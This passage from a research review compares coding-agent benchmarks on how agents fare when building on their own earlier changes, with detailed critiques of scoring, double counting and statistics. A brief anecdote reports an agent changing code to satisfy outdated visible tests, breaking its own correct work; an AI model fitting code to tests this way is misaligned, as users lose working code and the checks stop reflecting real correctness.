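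A summary for general readers on the ICML 2026 page for *EvoClaw*, another name for the same benchmark, misstates two of these results. The 80% is an average score that includes partial credit, but the summary gives it as the share of isolated tasks that agents solved. The 13% is the share of milestones that the best model resolved, but the summary gives it as the share of projects that agents fully completed.

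SWE-Milestone's isolated runs also help test whether later steps are simply harder. In the continuous version, agents resolve mostly early milestones, and their cumulative scores level off. When the same models start each milestone from the reference code, their cumulative scores keep growing almost steadily. If the later milestones were much harder, the isolated scores would level off too.

### Why the SWE-Milestone gap is so large

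Part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from how their tasks are set up. SWE-Milestone has 9 to 23 milestones per repository, while SWE-STEPS has at most 11 pull requests per chain. SWE-STEPS also gives the agent up to three tries at each pull request, with the error output to guide it, whereas a SWE-Milestone agent that overlooks a mistake may never find out about it.

The scoring probably widens the gap further. A milestone averages 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, so one fault in widely used code can outweigh all the new work. Suppose a milestone has two fail-to-pass tests, and the agent passes both but breaks 20 old tests. Recall is 100%, precision is 3 ÷ 23 = 13%, and the score is 23%.

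If the agent doesn't repair the fault, the same 20 tests will fail at the next milestone. Deng and colleagues appear to identify broken tests by comparison with the reference code, not with the agent's own code at the start of the milestone. In that case, the next milestone would also score 23% if it had two fail-to-pass tests and the agent passed both without breaking anything else. This fits their analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, in which inherited failures and tests that could no longer run make up a growing share of the problems at later milestones. Isolated runs don't carry failures forward, so the drop from 80% to 38% reflects both new mistakes and old ones counted again.

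The high isolated score also partly reflects how Deng and colleagues wrote the task descriptions. Reviewers ran a strong agent on each milestone in isolation, checked which fail-to-pass tests it failed, and added to the description any necessary detail that the agent could not have inferred. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. The score shows that the milestones are solvable from the reference code, but it doesn't predict how agents would do on tasks with unrevised descriptions.

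This process may subtly favour the isolated version, where an agent can infer some details, such as a naming convention, from the developers' earlier code. Reviewers had no reason to add such a detail if agents starting from that code got it right. In the continuous version, the agent may have already chosen a different convention, so it can't infer the developers' choice from the code. But Deng and colleagues ran whole sequences to look for such gaps, and the second round of revisions changed scores by at most 2 points, so missing details are unlikely to explain most of a 40-point drop.

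Deng and colleagues conclude that agents keep their ability to add features but fail to prevent regressions, because cumulative recall in the continuous version keeps growing almost steadily while precision levels off. But steady growth can still be slower than in isolation. An average score above 80% requires an average recall above 67% under the score formula, and the best recall in the continuous version is 56%, so the agents also delivered less of the new behaviour than in isolation.

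The two benchmarks' results agree on that point but differ on regressions, which are severe in SWE-Milestone and no more common in SWE-STEPS' Global setting than in isolation. This is most likely because SWE-Milestone runs thousands of existing tests after each submission without showing the agent the results, while SWE-STEPS runs a few dozen per pull request and reports the failures to the agent in time to fix them.

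## How failures left in the code affect later changes

The comparisons in SWE-STEPS and SWE-Milestone changed the agent's starting code and its conversation together. ChainSWE (Jin et al., July 2026) varied the code but gave the agent a fresh conversation for every bug. The benchmark's 100 chains contain 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects.

### The same bugs from two starting points

ChainSWE's two main conditions are called ORACLE and SEQ. For the third bug in a chain, they work as follows.

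- In ORACLE, the evaluator resets the repository to the start of the chain and applies the developers' fixes and tests for the first two bugs. The agent then works on the third.
- In SEQ (for "sequential"), the agent has already attempted the first two bugs itself, and the evaluator has committed its patches. The harness restarts before each bug, so the agent remembers nothing. The chain continues even if a fix fails.

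Seven models attempted every bug in both conditions, with at most 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug. Each model ran with three ways of managing its context window, for 21 combinations. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in ORACLE and 36.5% in SEQ, and all 21 combinations did worse in SEQ. GPT-5.5 had the smallest relative drop, from 69.1% to 49.0% in one context setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest, from 48.4% to 25.0% in a different setting.

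The results by position show that the drop is not simply due to later bugs being harder. These results are averaged here over all 21 combinations for the 97 chains with exactly three bugs.

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes (ORACLE) | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Agent's own earlier fixes (SEQ) | 56% | 35% | 22% |

Both conditions start the first bug from identical code, and their success rates on it are almost equal, so chance has little effect on the averages. Later bugs are slightly easier than the first when the agent starts from the developers' code, but its success rate falls at each step when it starts from its own code. The "up to 70%" drop in the paper's abstract is the relative loss on the third bug in one context setting, from 68.4% to 20.6%.

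### What counts as a chain error

Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the agent fixed the bug in ORACLE but not in SEQ. In the simplest context setting, which keeps the whole transcript, they count 318 chain errors among 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%). The share is 43% for second bugs and 52% for third.

The paper treats every chain error, meaning a bug fixed in ORACLE but not in SEQ, as damage from the agent's earlier work. This goes too far, because agents often succeed in one run and fail in the next, and each condition seems to have had only one run per bug. Suppose every later bug had a 65% chance of being fixed, whichever code the agent started from. Then the ORACLE run would fix 65% of the bugs that failed in SEQ, and all of those would count as chain errors. The fall in the overall success rate is better evidence of damage. Working out how many chain errors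 are due to chance would also require the number of bugs fixed in SEQ but not in ORACLE, which the paper doesn't report.

### Changing too much or too little

The paper compares the agent's earlier patch with the developers' and sorts the causes of chain errors into two groups. Overshoots change files that the developers left alone, and undershoots leave out changes that the developers made.

The main example of an overshoot comes from Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital circuits. The developers fixed a bug by changing four files. The agent also rewrote three files that had nothing to do with the bug. A later issue concerned two of those three files, and all eight tests for it failed.

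An overshoot can also be small. In DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, GPT-5.5 changed one line that the developers' fix didn't touch, which made a function return text instead of raw bytes. The next bug involved the same file, and four older tests failed after the agent's fix for it. When GPT-5.5 started from the developers' code, it fixed that bug without trouble.

The main example of an undershoot is the MONAI chain described earlier, in which the agent left out supporting changes that a later test needed.

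Undershoots are about nine times as common as overshoots among the chain errors that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file. They note that an agent has usually done both by the third bug. An undershoot can also be a complete failure to fix the bug. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's entire patch for the second bug was a script that reproduced the problem, with no change to the library. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents are too cautious.

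Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of failures may come from requirements an agent could not have inferred. Cuadron and Gupta looked for this problem in BOBA-Bench and removed 14 chains. In each, a model passed a hidden test when starting from the developers' code but failed it when starting from its own, because the test relied on how the developers had written an earlier change.

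### How the damage appears in the tests

The 318 chain errors show up in the test results in three ways:

- In 40%, a pass-to-pass test fails. The paper calls this breaking working code.
- In 25%, the agent breaks nothing else, but a fail-to-pass test for the current bug still fails.
- In 34%, the agent produces no usable patch, or the test suite can't start.

The second outcome occurred in another Amaranth chain. GPT-5.5 changed only two of the four files that the developers changed in their first fix. It then edited the right file for the second bug, but a test for that bug still failed because GPT-5.5's first fix was incomplete.

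The third outcome doesn't always mean that the agent wrote a bad patch. To fix one bug in brutils, a library for checking Brazilian identity numbers and similar data, the developers changed seven files and GPT-5.5 changed two. When the evaluator tested the next fix, the test suite failed to load, so no test could pass.

Broken working code is the most common result, at 40%, which is odd because agents mostly change too little, by a ratio of nine to one. The mismatch probably arises because some of the tests counted in that 40% had never passed on the agent's code.

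### One failure counted twice

ChainSWE takes its pass-to-pass lists from the original single-task datasets, whose designers made them by running tests on the developers' code. A later bug's list can therefore include the test for an earlier bug, so an agent that never fixed the earlier bug fails the later one too.

This probably happened after DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted only a script. The paper reports that "previously passing tests" failed at the next bug. Some of those tests may well have checked the behaviour that the missing fix should have added.

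In SEQ, when agents had failed an earlier bug in a chain, they fixed the third bug at most about 8% of the time. This limit is calculated from the averages. Agents fixed the third bug in 22% of chains and every bug in 17%, so they fixed the third after an earlier failure in only about 5% of chains. They failed the second bug in 65% of chains, so at least that many had an earlier failure, and 5% is about 8% of 65%.

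The same calculation for ORACLE shows that agents fixed the third bug in at least 56% of the chains where they had failed an earlier one. They fixed the third bug in 65% of all chains and every bug in 20%, so in 45% they fixed the third after an earlier failure. At most 80% of chains had an earlier failure. The difference is that ORACLE replaces the agent's failed fix with the developers' patch before the next bug.

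A drop this large, from at least 56% to about 8%, is what one would expect if the tests for many later bugs also check the earlier ones. But double counting can't explain the whole drop, because in a quarter of the chain errors only the current bug's own tests failed. Rescoring the SEQ runs on fail-to-pass tests alone, much as Pan and colleagues score the current tests separately in SWE-Maintain, would show how much of the drop remains.

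The calculation also explains why the share of fully solved chains fell only from 20.0% to 17.0% when agents built on their own work, while the success rate per bug fell by 22 percentage points. Nearly all the extra failures were in chains where the agent had already failed to fix a bug.

### How large the drop is

The paper's figures for the size of the drop are inconsistent. An appendix splits the results into six groups by the dataset each bug came from. The lowest SEQ success rate in any group is 37.2%, but the reported overall average is 36.5%, and an average can't be lower than every group's rate. Weighting the groups by their number of chains gives a drop from about 57% to 49%, a third of the drop in the main result.

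The count of 663 failures doesn't fit the main results either. Seven models made 1,358 attempts at second and third bugs in the simplest context setting, and at the reported success rates about 900 of those would have failed. The main results may count runs in which the agent never properly attempted the bug as failures, while the appendix and the error analysis leave them out. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference. Every table shows a drop, but it could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 points.

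Two features of the design may exaggerate the drop. First, chains were selected based on Qwen3.7-Max's success in ORACLE, which favours bugs that are easy because of something in the developers' earlier fixes. Some filter like this is useful, though, because performance can't drop on a bug that no model can fix.

ORACLE also adds the developers' tests for earlier bugs to the repository, where the agent can read and run them. The description of SEQ mentions adding only the agent's patches. If SEQ omits the tests, agents lose a useful guide. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta found that making earlier tests visible raised success by 4 to 5 points for two models.

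### Success by number of earlier failures

BOBA-Bench is a better test of whether old failures cause new ones. Cuadron and Gupta grouped requests by how many earlier requests in the chain were still failing when the agent began. They didn't count inherited failures against the current request, which avoids the double counting. The table gives success rates for five of the ten models and the average of all ten.

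| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.2% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |
| Average of ten models | 93.5% | 88.3% | 82.4% | 73.6% |

All ten models do worse with each additional earlier failure. On average, one earlier failure nearly doubles the failure rate, from 6.5% to 11.7%. This effect is far milder than the collapse in ChainSWE. The models here are newer and the tasks are different, but the scoring rule probably explains much of the difference.

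Later failures in a chain are also less likely than first failures to break something that worked before (21% versus 44%). In most of the other later failures, the agent didn't get the new behaviour working.

The table can't prove that the old failures cause the new ones, because requests with many earlier failures left in the code come from harder chains and later positions. In an earlier set of runs, with one continuous conversation per chain, Claude Fable 5 failed 92.5% of requests that had five or more such failures. But there were only 106 of these requests, all in chains that had already gone badly. Cuadron and Gupta call the trend in those runs descriptive.

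### The same requests from the developers' code

To control for difficulty, Cuadron and Gupta reran requests that came straight after a failed one, using the same model but starting from the developers' code. They did this for three models, at 120 to 256 points in the chains, with two attempts at each. The table shows how often the models failed, again leaving out inherited failures.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
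|---|---|---|---|
| Requests after a success, on the agent's code | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Requests after a failure, on the agent's code | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Requests after a failure, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Reduction from using the developers' code | 8.7 points | 15.0 points | 19.4 points |

For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a large part of the apparent effect of earlier failures comes from harder requests. Fable 5's failure rate is 18 points higher after a failure than after a success, and about half of that gap remains even when the model starts from working code. For Kimi K3, the state of the code accounts for the whole gap.

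The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from −2 to 20 points, so its result alone is compatible with no effect. The intervals for the other two models are clearly above zero. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also ran with a different reasoning setting in the control. The control used fresh conversations, while the original attempts continued an old one, but restarting the conversation on the broken code didn't help either of those two models. The developers' code also had different authors from the broken code, so removing the failure may not explain the whole reduction.

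Even so, this is stronger evidence than ChainSWE's, because it compares the same requests without counting old failures against the agent. It suggests that an unrepaired failure typically raises the chance of failing the next request by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Failures left in the code also affect later changes to other parts of it. When the next request didn't touch the same code as the failed one, starting from the developers' code still reduced failures by 14 to 26 points. These estimates have very wide margins of error, so they don't show that distant failures do more harm than nearby ones. But they fit the earlier news feed example, where the later change depended on the earlier one's behaviour rather than on shared lines.

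### Old failures mostly stay in the code

Agents in BOBA-Bench aren't told when their code has failures, and they rarely notice and repair them later. Across the first attempts of all ten models, 12,401 tests failed at some point, and only 27% of them ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Because most failures were never repaired, the models had at least one old failure in their code during 14% to 28% of their requests.

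The share of tests repaired ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 5 to 33% for Claude Opus 5.5. Counting tests makes Opus 5 look worse than it was, since one fault can cause many tests to fail. Opus 5 fully repaired 22% of the chains it had broken, about the same as the average model.

A chain from cleo, a library for building command-line programs, shows how a failure can last. At the eighth request, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, labels that a programmer puts on a function, here to turn it into a command. The ninth request was to let programmers combine them. GPT-5.6 had no memory of its earlier work, but it saw in the project's history that the decorators were new. It concluded that it didn't need to preserve their behavior and redesigned them. Two tests from the eighth request then failed and kept failing through all 11 remaining requests.

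An agent may also build on its own mistake. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that reused its faulty logic in the next change and failed the new tests for the same reason. It passed those tests when it started from the developers' code.

Trying to repair an old failure can also do damage. While working on lkml, a library that reads and writes files in a data-modelling language, Fable 5 noticed that two of the repository's visible tests were failing. They were out of date because an earlier request had changed the behaviour they checked, and only the hidden copies reflected the change. Fable 5 changed the code to pass the old tests, which broke its own correct work from the second and third requests. It undid the damage three requests later. In a real project, the developers would normally have updated the visible tests along with the code.

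## Whether agent-written code that passes its tests is harder to build on

Agents do worse when they build on their own earlier changes than when they build on the developers'. Unrepaired failures explain at least part of this, but code that passes every test can also be hard to change, a problem programmers call technical debt. Suppose an agent fixes the double-space bug in the `slugify` library by pasting the same clean-up code into the functions for web addresses, file names and search terms. All the tests pass. When the agent is next asked to treat tabs like spaces, it updates two of the copies but misses the third. If the three functions had shared the clean-up code, one edit would have been enough.

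The two explanations lead to different predictions:

- If inherited failures cause the cost, it should disappear when the agent's earlier code passes all the earlier tests.
- If agents write code that is harder to extend, they should still do worse on their own code when it passes those tests.

In the first case, rerunning the earlier tests after every change would protect later work, but in the second, someone would also have to improve the design of code that already works.

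### The same tasks on two histories

Pan and colleagues designed SWE-Maintain, published in October 2026, to separate the two explanations. In each of its 100 chains of three changes, an agent attempts the second and third changes twice. One run starts from the developers' patches for the earlier changes, and the other starts from the agent's own. Both runs use a fresh conversation, the same instruction and the same hidden tests, so only the starting code differs.

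The experiment covered five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four of the systems let the model explore the repository, and the fifth, Agentless, follows a fixed routine of finding the fault, writing a patch and checking it. One of the ten combinations finished only 98 chains, which leaves 1,996 pairs of runs.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. All ten combinations did worse, by between 0.5 and 9.5 points. Both runs start from identical code at the first change, so any difference there is due to chance. The runs in the agent's own history did 1.8 points better on that change, so luck doesn't explain the later drop. The drop grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, where the code contained two of the agent's changes.

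The drop was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. For 68% of the later tasks, the agent's code was already failing earlier tests when the task began. The table separates these tasks from the rest, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs of runs | New task solved: difference | New task solved and earlier tests pass: developers' code | Same, agent's code | Difference |
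|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

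The last row leaves out 10 tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already completed by accident, and 18 that the researchers couldn't check.

The agents solved about 112 fewer new tasks on their own code, and about 103 of those were in repositories that already failed earlier tests (the second row). The 1.9% in that row counts the old failures against the agent again, but the 7.6-point drop counts only the new task's tests.

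The results rule out a large disadvantage from the design of agent code that passes the earlier tests, but not one of two or three points. Pan and colleagues conclude that such code is as good a starting point as the developers', citing the +2.7 in the last row, whose interval rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. But that figure also depends on whether the earlier tests still passed after the new task. On the new task alone, the difference is −1.1 points, and the interval includes a disadvantage of up to 3.8. The combined figure is higher because agents solved the new task but broke an earlier test less often when they worked on their own code.

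The results for the amount of work are similar. On the 325 tasks where both runs succeeded, including on the earlier tests, agents used about 3% more tokens when building on their own code, but the interval includes zero. OpenHands was the exception, using 19% more.

### Looking only at work the agent got right

The passing group contains only earlier work that the agent got right, which limits what the result applies to. This selection doesn't make the comparison within the group unfair, because each task appears in both columns.

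The tasks in the passing group are easier. Agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of those in the failing group. An easy fix leaves less room for poor design. The hidden tests also often call functions by the names the developers gave them, so code that passes probably resembles the developers' code more than most agent code does.

Code in the failing group may also be badly organised, since an agent that misunderstands a task may produce code with both problems. The 7.6-point drop could therefore include the effects of both. When the inherited failures consisted only of wrong results, with no missing names or mismatched functions, the drop was 4.4 points, but the two effects can't be separated in that figure either.

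Technical debt also has little chance to build up in SWE-Maintain. The developers' patch for a typical change is 17 lines in a repository of about 1,700, so the agent's version of the code is mostly identical to the developers'. And 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier ones. Debt could still cause failures in individual cases. In the scheduling library described earlier, the agent's Python 3 fix passed its own tests and the next task's, then caused a crash at the third task. In the last row of the table, agents completed 36 tasks only when they started from the developers' code, but 53 only when they started from their own.

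### Longer stretches of verified code

BOBA-Bench tests much longer stretches of agent-written code. Cuadron and Gupta had each model implement the first 4, 9 or 14 requests of a chain, retrying each one until it passed its hidden tests. The model then attempted the next request eight times starting from its own code and eight times starting from the developers' code for the same point in the chain.

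Across eleven models, the difference ranged from −3.6 to +0.8 points, with an average drop of about 1 point. The drop was unlikely to be due to chance for only three models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which each dropped 3 to 4 points.

If technical debt were accumulating, the difference should grow along the chain. For the first five models tested, it ranged from −3.3 to +2.8 points after 14 requests, and every interval included zero. By then the agent has written a large part of the program. Over a full chain of 20 requests, the developers' patches typically add nearly as much code as the repository had at the start. These results largely answer the objection that SWE-Maintain's changes are too small, though the intervals after 14 requests are wide.

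A drop of a few points can still matter when success rates are this high. Claude Opus 5 completed 94.8% of requests on the developers' code and 91.2% on its own, so its failure rate rose from 5.2% to 8.8%. If each request in a chain of 20 succeeded independently at those rates, the share of chains with no failures would fall from 34% to 16%. For most of the models, the measured difference is too small to have an effect like this.

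This comparison also has a selection problem, because it includes only points that the model reached with every earlier request passing. Depending on the model, 9 to 22 of the 140 repositories had no such points. Cuadron and Gupta had also removed the 14 chains with unfair hidden tests. Models had failed those tests when building on their own code but passed them when building on the developers' code, so removing the chains reduced the measured disadvantage of agent code.

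In this experiment, hidden tests accepted or rejected each piece of work, which a user can't easily reproduce. In ordinary use, the agent often can't tell which of its changes would have passed. The result covers only how good agent code is when it is correct, not how often it is correct.

### CodeThread's opposite result

Patel, Hou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026). Their method, CodeThread, turns a task from an existing benchmark into two steps.

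1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions involved in the task but keep their names and parameters. A language model writes a description of what the functions should do.
2. An agent rewrites the functions from that description.
3. The researchers keep the rewritten code only if it passes all of the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests and still fails the fail-to-pass tests. This is meant to ensure that the old behaviour is back and that the benchmark's bug or missing feature is still there to work on.
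4. The agent attempts the original benchmark task twice, once on the rewritten functions and once on the developers' original ones.

They prepared 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks, and ran four models once in each condition. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. This figure is based on the tasks where all four models passed the filter in step 3. Only about 406 tasks qualify, including 16 from FeatBench, the smallest benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench therefore comes from a single task, and GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points comes from two.

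The full results for each model give a steadier picture. The totals below add up the successes across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Solved on developers' code | Solved on agent's code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 583 | 322 (55.2%) | 295 (50.6%) | −4.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 519 | 249 (48.0%) | 244 (47.0%) | −1.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 704 | 374 (53.1%) | 312 (44.3%) | −8.8 |
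| MiniMax M2.5 | 754 | 417 (55.3%) | 380 (50.4%) | −4.9 |
| All four | 2,560 | 1,362 (53.2%) | 1,231 (48.1%) | −5.1 |

The average drop is about 5 points. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the two conditions gave different results on 454 attempts, and in 64.3% of those the agent succeeded only when building on the developers' code (about 292 attempts, against 162 where it succeeded only on agent-written code).

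Patel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 405 of the disagreements to find out what distinguishes these two groups. The clearest signal in the agent's first change was a difference from the developers' code in input validation or error handling, such as an extra check, a default value in place of an error, or a different type of error. With such a difference, the odds that only the developers' code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The odds were also higher if the agent wrote more code for its second change when building on its own functions than when building on the developers'. But that extra code comes from the later attempt and could be a symptom of trouble, so it doesn't identify a fault in the inherited code.

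Suppose the developers' version of `slugify` raises an error when an article has no title, and the agent's version returns an empty address. No existing test covers missing titles, so both versions pass. The next task is to warn editors about untitled articles, and an agent adds code that catches the error and shows a warning. This works with the developers' version, but with the agent's version there is no error to catch, so editors never see the warning.

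This is closer to an undetected failure than to code that is hard to extend. The agent's function behaves differently from the developers' in a case the tests did not cover, but it is no more complicated and may be easy to read.

The statistical model explains only a small part of the pattern. A language model also reviewed 262 attempts that succeeded only on the developers' code and in which the agent's functions differed from the developers' in more than style. It traced the failing test to that difference in 20.6% of them and judged the failure unrelated in 74.4%. Many of the unrelated failures may be due to chance, since each condition was run only once. Another 162 attempts succeeded only on the agent's code, so chance could explain a similar number of the 292 that succeeded only on the developers' code.

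### How the three results could fit together

The three experiments set different standards for the agent's earlier code.

| | SWE-Maintain | BOBA-Bench | CodeThread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's earlier work | One or two small changes | 4, 9 or 14 requests | Functions rewritten from a description |
| Tests it had to pass | Tests for each earlier change | Hidden tests for each earlier request | The original task's pass-to-pass tests |
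| Attempts per starting point | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Average difference on the next task | −1.1 points | About −1 point | About −5 points |

Differences in the tests may explain much of the disagreement. In SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench, every earlier change has tests for the behaviour it was supposed to add. CodeThread relies on the pass-to-pass tests supplied by the original benchmark, and some tasks have none. Cuadron and Gupta found such tests in 97.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 49.1% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Without them, CodeThread's filter only requires the rewritten code to fail the next task's tests, which broken code also does.

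SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 88 of the 131 successes lost in CodeThread, and the drop there is 6.4 points. On Verified, where nearly every task has pass-to-pass tests, the drop is 3.1 points, which is within SWE-Maintain's range for the new task alone and similar to the drops for the three weakest results in BOBA-Bench. Some of CodeThread's larger effect may therefore come from inherited failures that no test detected. Repeating the analysis on only the tasks with a reasonable number of pass-to-pass tests would be a simple check.

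The filter may also remove some of the best agent code. If an agent rewrites a function well enough to avoid the original bug, the code passes the fail-to-pass tests, and Patel and colleagues reasonably discard it because there is nothing left to fix. They acknowledge that this could bias the sample. They write that most tasks survive the filter, but GLM 4.7 kept only 51% of the 1,377 tasks and MiniMax M2.5 only 55%.

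The developers' code has another advantage in CodeThread, because the second step is then the original benchmark task. The issue text describes the bug as it appears in their code, and the models may have memorized the solution, which would fit the developers' functions better than rewritten ones.

Newer models may also write code that is easier to build on. CodeThread's models are older than those in the other two studies. GLM 4.7 lost 8.8 points in CodeThread. In BOBA-Bench, GLM-5.2 lost 2.6 points and GLM-5.3 lost 0.6. The GPT models had little or no loss in either study. These comparisons mix different tasks and tests, so they are only weak evidence of a trend.

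In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to gain from their own history when their earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed to modify. The agents also used 14% fewer tokens for each standard-deviation increase in this overlap. These findings don't fit as well with the explanation that CodeThread makes the agent edit functions it has just written. If such edits exposed hidden technical debt, overlap should have hurt in SWE-Maintain too.

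The evidence suggests that well-tested agent code lowers the score on the next task by 0 to about 3 points, depending on the model. An unrepaired failure lowers it far more, by an estimated 9 to 19 points in BOBA-Bench.

### Complexity, duplication and later failures

Several studies measure the code directly instead of giving an agent another task. They use static measures, which a program calculates from the text of the code without running it.

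For SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues used SonarQube to track cognitive complexity, which rises with nested and branching code, and the SQALE index, an estimate of technical debt. They plotted both along chains in three repositories, with the agent keeping its code and conversation throughout each chain. The agents' code generally became more complex than the developers' code, which sometimes became less complex along the chain. In their main example, Haystack, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests, but the estimated debt in its code jumped near the end.

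These curves describe the code, but Shastry and colleagues didn't test whether agents with higher debt fail more of the later pull requests. In the Haystack example, the agent failed none. The sample is also very small, and its description is inconsistent. They report using chains of more than five pull requests from the Mini subset, but Haystack has only seven pull requests there, split between two chains. Every chain has at least three, so neither can have more than four.

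SlopCodeBench has more data. Orlanski and colleagues define two measures for the programs that agents write and then extend. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions:

- Mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- Erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

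Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 36 lines, and three functions with complexity 4 and 9 lines each. The first has a mass of 72 and the others have a mass of 12 each, so erosion is 72 ÷ 108, or 67%. If a small edit reduced the first function's complexity to 10, erosion would drop to zero. In small programs, the measure can therefore change sharply after a minor edit.

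Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding branches to it. Compared with 473 Python repositories, mostly written by people, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Erosion also rose in 53% of the repositories, so some decline is normal. The agents were quickly adding whole features to new programs, while many of the repositories were mature projects, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

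Orlanski and colleagues tested the link to failure more directly by giving three models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid.

| Model | Erosion: normal prompt | Erosion: quality prompt | Checkpoints passed: normal prompt | Checkpoints passed: quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

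The code became much less eroded, but none of the models passed more checkpoints. If erosion were a major cause of later failures, cleaner code should have helped. These results therefore provide no evidence that lower erosion prevents failures, though the prompt might have distracted the models enough to cancel a benefit, and three to eight checkpoints per problem may be too few for one to appear.

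Two of the three experiments that compared agent code with developers' code also checked whether static measures of the code predict which tasks go wrong. In CodeThread, Patel and colleagues found that none of their four measures of the first change helped predict the outcome. In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its extra lines and complexity, and found none clearly linked to failure on the next task. But they had only 36 failures, too few to rule out even large effects. However, when the agent's changed code was simpler than the developers', agents more often succeeded on tasks they had failed when starting from the developers' code.

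Poor scores on these measures may still matter to human maintainers, who have to read the code, but none of these experiments tested how well people can extend it.

### Agent code in real projects

Data from real projects can show what happens after people accept an agent's work. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and humans opened 4,027. Kraishan searched the 90 days after each merge for reverts, which are commits that undo earlier work.

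The revert rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for OpenAI Codex and 14.5% for Devin. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had rates close to the human one. Revert rates differed more between agents than between agents overall and humans.

Reverts are a real outcome, unlike a complexity score, but they don't show whether the next change was harder to make. The study also measured nesting, branching and suspicious patterns in the added code, but didn't test whether these predicted reverts. The revert count is rough because it relies on the wording of commit messages for the file that each pull request changed most. It may include reverts of other people's changes to that file and miss rewrites that the messages don't mention.

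Kraishan also found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code. Claude Code had the lowest rate, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. Most of that gap comes from the size of the pull requests. The median pull request had 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for humans, but the study counted follow-up commits to only one file in each. Before adjusting for size, the difference between Claude Code and humans was negligible.

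Like the passing group in SWE-Maintain, the merged code is a selected sample, because reviewers had already approved it. People also choose which tasks to give to which agent. Codex may have a low revert rate because its users gave it simple, well-defined jobs.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) likewise finds that developers change AI-generated files less often, and by smaller amounts, than human-written files. It warns against taking this as proof of quality. Developers may leave a file alone because it works, because they find it hard to understand, or because nobody uses it.

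## What carrying the conversation forward adds or costs

Coding assistants often handle several requests in a single session, so the agent still sees its earlier messages as it works on each new one. In SWE-Maintain and the ChainSWE results so far, each change began in a new conversation, so the agent saw its earlier work only as code. To measure the effect of the earlier conversation, researchers keep the code the same and vary what the agent retains from that conversation.

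### What the conversation contains and how it grows

The conversation from the first `slugify` fix can save time on the next request, since the agent already knows how to run the tests and what else calls the function. But it may contain the agent's claim that extra spaces are no longer a problem. If the fix handles two spaces but not three, that claim is wrong, and an agent that trusts it has less reason to check.

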